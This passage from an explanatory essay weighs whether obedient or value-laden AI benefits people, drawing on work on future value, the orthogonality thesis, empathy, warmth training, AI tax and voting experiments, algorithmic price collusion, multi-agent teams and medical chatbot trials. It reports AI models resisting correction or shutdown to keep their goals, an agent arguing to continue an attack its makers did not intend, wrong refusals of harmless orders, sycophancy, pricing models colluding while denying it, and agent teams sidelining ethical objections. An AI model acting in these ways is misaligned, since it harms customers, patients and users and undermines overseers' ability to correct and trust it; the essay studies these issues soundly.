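Making survival certain adds 2 percentage points of expected value, while achieving the best feasible future if humanity survives adds 72, which is 36 times as much. This ratio depends heavily on the assumption that a future with survivors is worth 10% of the best. If it were worth 50%, the gains would be 10 and 40 points, a ratio of only 4. MacAskill also thinks the quality of the future is probably harder to influence than survival, so he claims only that the two deserve roughly similar priority.

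The low 10% figure comes from the idea that a wonderful world could contain a terrible mistake. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like, without war or environmental destruction. Such a world might also contain huge numbers of digital beings, meaning software with feelings or interests. If people could own them like any other software, most beings might have far worse lives than they could have had. If digital beings could vote, they might soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster for anyone who thinks human values are especially important. An obedient AI could build either world, and the people who asked for it might never notice the mistake.

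Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of a future as the product of many factors. If four of five factors are perfect and the fifth is at 10%, their product is 10%, but their average is 82%. Someone who thinks that good things mostly add up, so that a failure in one area leaves the rest intact, will therefore be much more optimistic about the same world.

The definition of value matters too. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a future as worth less than 60% of the best one if a gamble with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than having that future for certain. Many people would refuse this gamble if the certain future were a common-sense utopia, which implies that they think the utopia is worth at least 60% of the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view is not intuitively obvious. Even if they are right, a future worth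 a small fraction of the best feasible one can be a very good place to live, as a participant points out in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*.

If "beneficial" means improving people's lives, the common-sense utopia would be enormously beneficial, and AI that produced it would support the optimists' claim. MacAskill's essays are a better argument against the stronger claim that obedient AI would bring about something close to the best possible world.

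### Reflection, trade and compromise

People with different values might come to agree once AI advisers correct their mistakes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a later essay in MacAskill's series, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Better forecasts could settle their disagreement.

Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that moral reflection would bring everyone to the same view. People have done little of it so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more. Similarly, two people who walk in any direction from the same spot will still be close together after 10 metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. People agree that health matters partly because it is useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone is healthy, somebody who values pleasure above all and somebody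 who values knowledge will want different things.

People may also ignore what they learn. Forethought gives the example of someone who is buying their partner a birthday present but suspects that, after countless years of reflection, they would no longer give their partner's interests special importance. Most people would buy the present anyway. Wealth also doesn't reliably make people generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would produce $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

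Forethought is more hopeful about trade between people who keep their different values. Suppose half of humanity cares only about bliss and the other half only about wisdom. If they divide the world's resources equally, each side gets half of what it wants. If they instead build a society whose members are 90% as blissful and 90% as wise as possible, each side gets 90%. Followers of two rival gods could not make such a deal if each side wanted people to worship its god exclusively, because nobody can do that for both gods.

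Trade also requires something to offer, so no one can bargain effectively for a moral view that no powerful person holds. Forethought therefore lists concentrated power as a major obstacle. Threats are another. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless someone who does care pays them. Even if few people carried out such threats, the suffering could outweigh much of the gains from trade.

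Forethought considers partial agreement followed by trade the most likely route to a very good future, but only under the right conditions. Thinking about these arguments led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the value of a future in which humanity survives from less than 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%, though both figures are personal judgements. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reader's response to the series, calls the central argument surprisingly robust but says the series often speculates too much about the future.

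If trade between people with different values works, obedient AI systems serving those people could still produce a good result. Enough people would have to keep some power, and someone would have to stop threats, but neither condition requires an AI with values of its own.

### Does intelligence bring good values?

MacAskill wants advanced AI to be "not merely corrigible but also loaded with good, reflective values". A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. Developers would not need to load good values into a system if intelligence produced them by itself.

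In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By "intelligence" he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. If an AI's goal led it to drop a clinic's expensive patients, better planning would help it do so and would not in itself make it want to keep them.

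The thesis is about what is possible, so it does not imply that intelligent machines will usually have bad goals. Bostrom suggests ways to predict a machine's goals, for example from what its designers intended or from the human mind it copies. A language model learns from human writing, much of it about kindness and fairness, so it may be far more likely to have familiar values than an agent picked at random from all possible agents. But those values would come from its training, and different training could produce an equally intelligent system with different values.

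Some philosophers object that a being that understood enough would see that cruelty is wrong, much as it would see that 7 is a prime number. This argument holds only if there are moral truths a machine could discover and discovering them would change what it does.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, and whether knowing them would motivate someone to act on them. Forethought argues that if no such truths exist, there is little reason to expect different minds to reach the same moral view. They could agree that pleasure is all that matters and still disagree about which experiences are most pleasant. If moral truths do exist, a mind might learn them without caring, just as many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't. Other philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely believe an act is wrong without some motivation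 to avoid it. Forethought points out that even if this is true, people might avoid learning truths that would require sacrifices, or have stronger motivations to act otherwise.

Bostrom's definition protects his thesis from much of this objection. Even if full understanding includes moral insight, a machine without that insight could still be extremely good at planning, and just as dangerous. An optimist needs to show that skill at planning can't grow far without moral insight, which is much harder to argue than that a perfectly wise being would be good.

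The attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence against relying on a machine's own insight to give it good values. At least one agent argued for continuing the attack although it knew that its makers did not intend it. The evidence is weak because an agent can know what its makers want without knowing what is morally right, and a much more capable system might reason differently. For now, it would be reckless to skip the work of giving a machine good values in the hope that it will discover them.

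### Obeying and refusing

An AI with good values can refuse a bad order. That could matter a great deal to people living under a dictator who has replaced his soldiers with machines. But an AI also makes mistakes, so it may refuse an order its owner was right to give.

Suppose a clinic gives its system 1,000 orders, 10 of them harmful. An obedient system carries out all 10. If an independent system judges 95% of orders correctly, it stops 9.5 of the harmful ones on average, but it also refuses 49.5 of the 990 harmless ones. These refusals are worthwhile if following a harmful order does more than about five times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. Forging prescriptions almost certainly does that much harm, but using a slightly unfair booking rule may not.

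Wrong refusals are worse than the nuisance assumed in the calculation if the system also resists correction. A system that cares about achieving its own goals has a reason to stop people from changing them, since it would no longer pursue them after the change. The more capable it is, the more likely it is to succeed. By contrast, if an obedient system does harm, a better owner can change its orders, or a new law can require the change.

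Copying an AI model makes errors in its values more serious. Clinic owners have different faults, so only some will give bad orders. But if every clinic uses the same model and it is wrong about which patients deserve treatment, the same patients may lose care everywhere.

People might also give an AI the wrong values without knowing it. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with grave moral wrongs, such as slavery and the subjugation of women, and that these often did not seem wrong at the time. A machine built to follow the values of respectable slave owners and resist all later changes would have been a catastrophe. MacAskill partly addresses this with the word "reflective", because reflective values can change. But a system's reflection could also lead it astray, so people would still need to be able to correct it.

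One compromise between complete obedience and complete independence is a system that refuses to take part in a few grave wrongs, tells its owner when it refuses, and still lets people retrain it or switch it off. Refusal leaves the owner free to look for another way, unlike secret sabotage or resistance to shutdown. This compromise is easier to defend than full independence while nobody can reliably check what values a system has learned. However, a dictator who controls the training could remove the refusals, and the system would write the clinic's letters if dropping expensive patients were not on its list of wrongs.

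### The case for machines that care

Empathy can mean recognising what another person feels, which psychologists call cognitive empathy, or being moved by it, which they call affective empathy. A con man may be good at recognising fear and loneliness and use that skill to choose his victims. *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (Christov-Moore and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2023) argues that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising and displaying feelings and neglected the part that makes people care, and warns that this could produce sociopathic machines.

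Christov-Moore and colleagues propose making machines vulnerable. A robot that must keep its own body working would have something like a stake in its own welfare, and it could learn to treat signs of harm in others as it treats signs of harm to itself. But caring about its own survival might also give a robot a reason to resist being switched off. Its designers would have to make its concern for others outweigh its concern for itself when the two conflicted. Nobody has shown that this works in a highly capable system.

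Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, made a related proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts", because the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He said he did not know how to do this technically.

Hinton's comparison of AI to a mother supports independent values more than obedience. A baby's cries influence its mother, but she still takes scissors away from it. An AI that cared for people as a mother does might overrule them for their own good, even when they were right. Mothers also tend to put their own children first, so a maternal AI would need to feel that way about everyone, or people without a maternal AI of their own would be worse off. Hinton's idea does offer a motive that lasts even when the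 AI is far more capable than people. Most mothers don't stop caring about their babies just because they could get away with it, whereas an employee may stop obeying a boss once he no longer needs the job.

### Bloom's objection

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling what others feel is a poor guide to helping them. He compares it to a spotlight, which lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He cites an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal disease who was waiting for treatment to relieve her pain. People who only had to decide what to do tended to leave her in the queue behind children in greater need, while those who first imagined how she felt tended to move her ahead of those children.

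Empathy is also insensitive to numbers. In another experiment that Bloom describes, people offered about as much money to develop a drug that would save one child as a drug that would save eight. When researchers included the single child's name and picture, people offered more for that child than for the eight.

In the clinic, an empathetic system might protect the frightened patient who writes a moving reply and neglect the patients who are too ill to write. Bloom instead recommends compassion guided by reasoning about what will help. By compassion he means caring about people and wanting them to do well without sharing their pain. Christov-Moore and colleagues can reply that reasoning alone gives a machine no motive to help anybody. Bloom would agree, because in his proposal the motive comes from compassion. The two sides disagree about whether a machine can acquire that motive without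 being able to suffer or share in suffering.

Human empathy may be narrow partly because a person can attend to only a few people at a time. A machine that could consider ten thousand patients at once might not be so narrow. But if it learned its concern from human stories and ratings, it might also learn the human bias towards named, appealing individuals. Either way, Bloom's objection does not apply to cognitive empathy, which a system that wants to help patients still needs in order to recognise when they are frightened.

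### Training chatbots to be warm

Many developers already train chatbots to sound caring. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how this affects the answers of five language models: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its content. They told GPT-4o to use the voice of the user's closest and most supportive friend, according to the instructions in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). They then trained each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with the original model.

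Both versions answered questions with known answers. The number of errors rose on every test after warmth training.

| Test | Questions | Increase in error rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 500 | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 125 | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 500 | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so the proportional increase was large on some tests. In one sample answer, a warm version of Llama-70b told the user "I'm so glad you reached out" and then wrongly suggested that many vegetarian foods in shops contain hidden meat.

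The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what the user said. It grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. The summary's figure of 10 to 30 points is well above the average for plain questions. The warm models were also about 40% more likely to agree with users who were wrong, which is called sycophancy.

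Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their replies were shorter, at 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length still left a gap of 6.99 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same conversations. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so training on new replies did not by itself cause the increase in errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

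Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in more than warmth. GPT-4o also marked the answers, although the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human judgements. All five models date from 2024, and a developer with better methods might avoid the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They do not know whether either would work.

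The experiment is a warning to developers that even a harmless-sounding objective like "be warm" can make models less accurate. This happened even though the training data was meant to preserve every fact. The result does not show that caring makes a system unreliable, because Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth by whether a model's words lead users to infer good intentions, and a model can meet that definition without having any. A doctor who truly cares about a sad patient has a reason to tell her that her belief about her medicine is dangerously wrong.

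### Rating the empathy of a reply

Studies that compare chatbots with clinicians also measure how empathetic their replies seem to people. *AI Chatbots Versus Human Healthcare Professionals* (Howcroft and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 such studies. In 13 of them, the chatbots' replies received higher empathy ratings than the clinicians'. The other two, both in dermatology, favoured the clinicians. In a pooled analysis of the 13 studies with usable data, the chatbots' advantage was equivalent to about 2 points on a 10-point scale.

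Comparisons of empathy between AI and clinicians may be unfair to clinicians. In a 2023 study, Ayers and colleagues asked health professionals to rate replies from ChatGPT and volunteer doctors to 195 medical questions from an internet forum. The professionals rated 45% of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with under 5% of the doctors'. But ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words, while the doctors' averaged 52. A doctor answering strangers for free between other jobs may care a great deal and still not mention how worrying the problem must be. The raters in such studies are also often outside readers rather than patients, and written replies can't show a doctor's tone of voice, touch or willingness to stay late.

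Ratings of text cannot show whether the writer feels concern, because a doctor who is moved by a patient's fear, a doctor who has learned the right phrases, and a chatbot can all write the same sentence. The high scores for chatbots' replies therefore do not settle whether a chatbot could feel anything, or show that anyone has built the kind of empathy that Christov-Moore and Hinton want.

Kind words may still comfort a patient. But if developers reward models for empathy ratings, they are using those ratings as a proxy for care, and a reply that agrees with a frightened patient may score better than one that corrects her. A better test would use cases where comforting the patient conflicts with her interests, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with false beliefs, and record the system's advice.

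## Laboratory experiments with AI that sets taxes, prices and group decisions

In a laboratory, researchers can give an AI system a written objective and measure who gains. Nobody can redefine the objective after seeing the results, so an experiment is a fair test of whether a well-directed, capable system benefits people. But the taxpayers and customers are usually simulated, and the people who do take part play for small sums.

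### A tax schedule designed by AI

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built a simulated economy in which four or ten AI workers collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. The workers differ in building skill, so the most skilled learn to build while the others gather materials and sell them. An AI planner sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers. The workers and the planner learn by trial and error. Each worker tries to get the most income after tax for the least labour, and the planner tries to maximise a measure of social welfare.

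One of the planner's objectives was equality multiplied by productivity. Suppose equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all workers have the same amount. An economy that produces 1,000 coins with an equality of 0.5 scores 500. A tax that cut output to 800 but raised equality to 0.7 would score 560, so the planner would choose it.

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a free market, a simplified version of the US federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that calculates the best tax rates from people's incomes and how strongly they respond to tax. In a very simple economy that met the formula's assumptions, the planner learned almost the same rates as the formula gave, which suggests that the method works. In the richer economy, the planner scored 12% higher than the formula with four workers and 8.6% higher with ten.

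The formula did worse partly because it assumes that one worker's decisions do not affect another's income. When the planner raised the tax on high incomes, the best builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the poorest gatherers earned less although their own tax rate had not changed. High earners also learned to lower their tax bills by shifting income from one year to another, but the planner still beat the formula.

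The designers, not the workers, chose the objective, and their choice affected which tax looked best. With ten workers, the US-style tax often beat Saez's formula on equality times productivity, but the formula always won on average welfare weighted toward workers with low incomes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the planner's advantage also depends on the simulation leaving out some of the ways people might respond. Real taxpayers can emigrate, work for cash or vote the planner out.

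An earlier paper by Zheng and colleagues, also called *The AI Economist* (2020), shows that results can change substantially when real people replace simulated workers. In simulation, its AI-designed taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16%. With people recruited online, an AI-designed tax achieved a trade-off similar to that of Saez's formula, though it did better on the measure that favours the poor. In the later paper, Zheng and colleagues warn that their results are not ready for use in real-world policy.

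### A rule that players voted for

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained a system to invent a rule for sharing money that would win a majority vote, so the people affected decided what counted as success.

Four people played an investment game for real money. In each round, every player received some coins and chose how many to put into a shared fund, which then grew by 60%. A referee divided the fund among them according to a rule. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the version of the game.

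The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. A second system then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these imitation players. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for one of the two. The more votes a rule received, the more likely the group was to play its last few rounds under it.

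| Rival | How it shares the fund | Main weakness | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | A player who adds 1 coin gets back only 0.4, so contributions fall | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | Each player gets back 1.6 times what they put in | Players who start rich stay far ahead | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | According to the share of their own coins that players put in | The richest player does not learn to contribute more | 54.5% |
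| Rule trained on selfish simulated players | Mostly to the three poorer players, when incomes differ | The richest player stops contributing | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees, paid for each vote | By their own judgement | They reward generous poor players too little | 63.3% |

The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that it gave almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. It narrowly beat that rule, but in the most unequal versions of the game it received only 47.4% of the votes, too close to half to show a preference either way. Beating these five rivals also doesn't prove that no other rule could beat it, since majority preferences can form a cycle.

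A vote gives an objective some legitimacy that equality times productivity lacks, but it can leave a minority unprotected. In this game, the minority was the one rich player, whom the other three could always outvote. The rule trained on selfish players favoured those three, but it still lost because the rich player stopped contributing and the whole group ended up with less.

The majority therefore had a reason to treat the rich player well, since it needed that player's coins. A minority with nothing to withhold would not have this protection. The AI's rule gives almost nothing to people who contribute little, and it would do so whether they refused to contribute or could not. The game never tested this, because every player had coins to give. Outside the laboratory, many of the people who most need help cannot contribute.

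Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, as countries do in their laws. Somebody would then have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly, so the vote would no longer settle the objective by itself. Koster and colleagues also reject government by AI. They want such systems to propose policies and elected people to decide whether to use them.

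### Statements for people who disagree

People can also use AI to look for points of agreement before they vote. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues introduced the Habermas Machine and tested it in a large UK study. Participants write their opinions on a question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how strongly the participants would endorse each one. The participants then criticise the result, and the system revises it.

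More than 56% of participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those written by human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The AI's statements included dissenting views instead of simply repeating the majority's. If the two had been equally good, about 50% of participants would have preferred the AI's, so its lead was real but modest. Its greater advantage may be scale. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI mediators can combine hundreds or thousands of opinions, far more than a human mediator could.

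People can prefer a statement without changing their minds. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the machine looks for "common ground", or claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara, the three patients who could not agree how to spend a grant, all endorse the statement "The clinic should be easier for patients to reach." They would still disagree about whether to pay for evening appointments or home visits.

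A system that maximises predicted endorsement may favour vague statements of this kind. The round of criticism helps because Ben can complain that the draft omits home visits. A statement that leaves the choice open can still be useful if it shows the group exactly what it must decide by voting or negotiation.

The machine does not tell participants anything new about the question. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine only seeks common ground among people who are already informed. If all three patients wrongly believed that a sleep clinic would cost almost nothing, the machine could help them agree on a plan they could not afford. *Habermolt* observes that participants, whose time is limited, still have to read, write and come back as the discussion continues, so a faster mediator does not save them much work.

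*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports the critic Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus. On this view, a group may have succeeded if it ends a discussion still divided but with a better understanding of its reasons, though a system whose objective is to maximise agreement would count this as a failure.

### How pricing algorithms learn not to compete

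A shop's pricing software is designed to benefit the shop, and customers have no say in its objective. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when two simulated sellers each let a learning algorithm set their prices. The algorithms had no instructions to cooperate and could not communicate.

Both used Q-learning, a simple method in which an algorithm fills in a table of how profitable each action is likely to be in each situation. In this market, each algorithm could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the last price that each seller had charged. There were therefore 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries in the table. After each period, the algorithm updated the entry for the price it had just charged:

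new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit this period + 0.95 × best entry for the next situation)

The learning rate, α, controls how quickly new experience replaces old. The 0.95 gives profit in the next period almost as much weight as profit now. At first the algorithm chooses prices at random to learn, and then it increasingly chooses the price with the highest entry.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result with a profit-gain index:

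index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if the sellers compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as they would under a single owner. In the main version of the market, each item costs 1 to supply, and the formulas give a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92. For every 100 potential customers, each seller would earn 22.3 at the competitive price and 33.7 at the monopoly price. A seller that earned 32.0 would have an index of (32.0 − 22.3) / (33.7 − 22.3) = 9.7 / 11.4 = 0.85. Calvano and colleagues found the same average index at the setting they examined most closely. Across all the learning settings they tried, the average was between 0.7 and 0.9.

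The algorithms kept prices high by punishing price cuts. A seller that cut its price briefly gained customers, but the other seller then cut its own price, and both gradually returned to the old level. Through repeated experience, each algorithm learned that cutting its price was unprofitable. High prices mostly disappeared when the algorithms had no memory, because they could not respond to a cut. When the weight on future profit was 0.35 instead of 0.95, the index fell to 0.16, and the limited choice of prices could account for about 0.12 of that 0.16.

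Memory and foresight therefore helped the sellers and hurt their customers. Each algorithm successfully pursued its owner's objective, as the advisers to the three fishing firms did, but here the owners gained. With three or four sellers, the algorithms colluded less but still kept prices well above the competitive level.

The main reason to doubt that this would happen in a real market is how long it took. At a middle setting, the algorithms needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle down, which would be 97 years if they changed prices once an hour. Prices started to rise much earlier, though.

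### Language models as price-setters

Language models do not need so much practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4, a model from 2023, into a market based on Calvano's. In each of 300 periods, each model received recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn, and set a price. Its main instruction was to maximise its user's long-run profit. Nobody told it to avoid competition or that its rival was also an AI.

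Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one, they added that the model should not do anything that undermined profitability. In the other, they encouraged it to take risks in order to learn and reminded it that a lower price usually leads to more units sold.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|---|
| Full competition | 1.47 | 0 |
| GPT-4, reminded that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | About 0.55 |
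| GPT-4, told not to undermine profitability | Higher, sometimes above the monopoly price | Close to 1 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 1 |

The 0.55 comes from the average profit of 28.6 that Fish and colleagues report. Both versions sound like ordinary business advice, but one left customers much worse off than the other.

The models' notes help to explain the high prices. Many of the notes that mentioned price wars included advice to avoid them. To test whether the notes affected pricing, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's plans with a warning about price wars, which raised its prices by 0.039 on average. Substituting a plan to undercut the rival lowered them by 0.038. These changes are small compared with the gap between competitive and monopoly prices, so the aim of avoiding price wars is probably only part of the explanation.

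Calvano's algorithms competed more when a number in their formula was changed to give future profit less weight. Fish and colleagues tried a written instruction instead, telling GPT-4 that earlier profit was always better than later profit. Average prices hardly changed, at 1.685 instead of 1.689, and the models wrote about price wars more often. GPT-4 also said that it would not help sellers collude, so a shop owner could not have relied on the model's own assurance.

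The problem also appeared in at least one newer generation of models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the instruction that had led to the higher prices. GPT-5.2's average price was 1.79, which would give an index of about 0.89 if both sellers charged exactly that.

Other tests have used different markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market among themselves. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

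These markets are much simpler than real ones, where a high price may attract a new competitor, a large customer can bargain, and a shop owner may overrule the software. Fish and colleagues cite research that found profit margins grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That fits their results but does not prove collusion, because a firm can also raise its margins by predicting demand better.

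Competition law may not cover this behaviour. Calvano and colleagues note that the law typically targets explicit agreements between competitors, and these algorithms made no such agreement. A regulator could test pricing software in a simulated market before firms used it, but because a few innocent-sounding words can change how the software behaves, the regulator would probably have to test the exact instructions as well as the model.

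### A team of agents that behaves worse than one

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The agents in each team worked together for the same client, so competition cannot explain the teams' results. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1 for both the teams and the single agents. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which trains its Claude models to follow a published set of principles called a constitution.

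In ten of the tasks, the AI acted as a consultancy and wrote a business proposal. The researchers based these tasks on cases where US federal agencies had acted against companies. One client, for example, was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that a lender in one of those cases had pursued through discriminatory loans. A language model graded the proposals on business value and on how well they followed principles from the constitution.

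The other two tasks were to write software. The first program recommended news articles, and the false articles in its data tended to attract more views. The second decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, and the program was supposed to keep both the average cost and the number of missed cases low. Nobody had said how many missed cases a given saving was worth, so each team or agent had to decide.

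On average, the teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents. In the sepsis task, teams produced most of the cheapest programs, which also missed the most cases. Human raters who did not know whether a team or a single agent had written each proposal also rated the teams lower on ethics in the consultancy tasks, giving their proposals 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals.

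Single agents refused to write a proposal more often, and these refusals received perfect ethics scores and poor business scores. But refusals explained only about a fifth of the single agents' lead in ethics, which was 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7 with refusals included and 2.27 without them.

Shen and colleagues found two likely causes in the agents' messages. A manager agent divided each job into parts, and agents with a narrow part, such as a financial forecast, often didn't consider whether the whole plan was ethical. Agents with a broader view sometimes raised concerns, but the others ignored these agents and then stopped emailing them. Checking each other's work did not reliably help. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a method that would recommend as much misinformation as possible, and a second agent, whose own method was more balanced, approved it.

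A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, removed most of the difference in two kinds of task but not in the third.

| Task | Team's ethics score minus single agent's, Opus 4.1 | Same difference, Opus 4.5 | Team's business score minus single agent's, Opus 4.1 | Same difference, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

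In the first two rows, the teams lost nearly all of their business advantage along with their ethical disadvantage. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from doing things a single agent would not do, rather than from better teamwork. In the news task, both teams and single agents were more careful with the newer model, but the gap between them remained.

The results also varied between developers. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. Teams of GPT-5-mini did worse at business than single agents because they struggled with basic tasks such as sending emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues claim only that the gap can occur in realistic tasks, not that every model has it.

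Related experiments suggest that how agents communicate can matter as much as which model they use. Großmann describes one in which letting agents with a shared goal talk privately led some of them to pursue conflicting goals and made the group less successful. In another, changing the order in which the agents interacted changed the group's decisions, even though the models and instructions stayed the same.

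The consultancy tasks stopped once the AI wrote a proposal. With a real company, a lawyer might reject the plan, an employee might report it, or a regulator might fine the firm. Clients might reject a proposal that a language model had graded highly. Shen and colleagues did not give the same tasks to human consultants, so their results do not show whether AI teams behave worse than human ones. People ran the companies in the original federal cases, and those companies' own lawyers and managers did not prevent the conduct that led to the cases.

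## Trials of AI in medicine

Medicine is a good place to test whether a capable AI system with a widely accepted objective helps people, because the purpose of medicine is less disputed than most and researchers can count how many patients recover. Medicine also has a long tradition of randomised trials, in which researchers use chance to decide which patients receive a treatment. If the treated and untreated groups are large enough, any clear difference between them afterwards probably comes from the treatment.

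An AI system's medical knowledge improves somebody's health only if several other steps also succeed. Suppose the bus driver who sleeps badly has sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and he asks a chatbot why he is always tired. The chatbot needs enough medical knowledge to recognise apnoea from a full description. He has to mention his snoring, or the chatbot has to ask about it. He then has to believe the answer and see a doctor, and the treatment has to work. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, he gets better in 0.8⁴ = 41% of cases. A chatbot with perfect medical knowledge would raise that only to 51%.

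Exam questions test only medical knowledge. Trials can show whether that knowledge is used in medical decisions, and the best trials also show whether those decisions improve patients' health.

### Chatbots and members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine they were ill. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The possible causes include meningitis and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain).

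The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the best course of action when given the full scenario |
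|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

When tested alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used them named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best course of action about as often but was significantly better at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of doing so. If participants using the models named a relevant condition in a third of cases, those odds imply a rate of about 47% for the control group. The models therefore seem to have made people worse at working out what was wrong.

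Participants did not always give the models all the relevant information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out details that the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. One participant seems to have held details back on purpose, to check the chatbot's suggestions against them.

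The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a British participant part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

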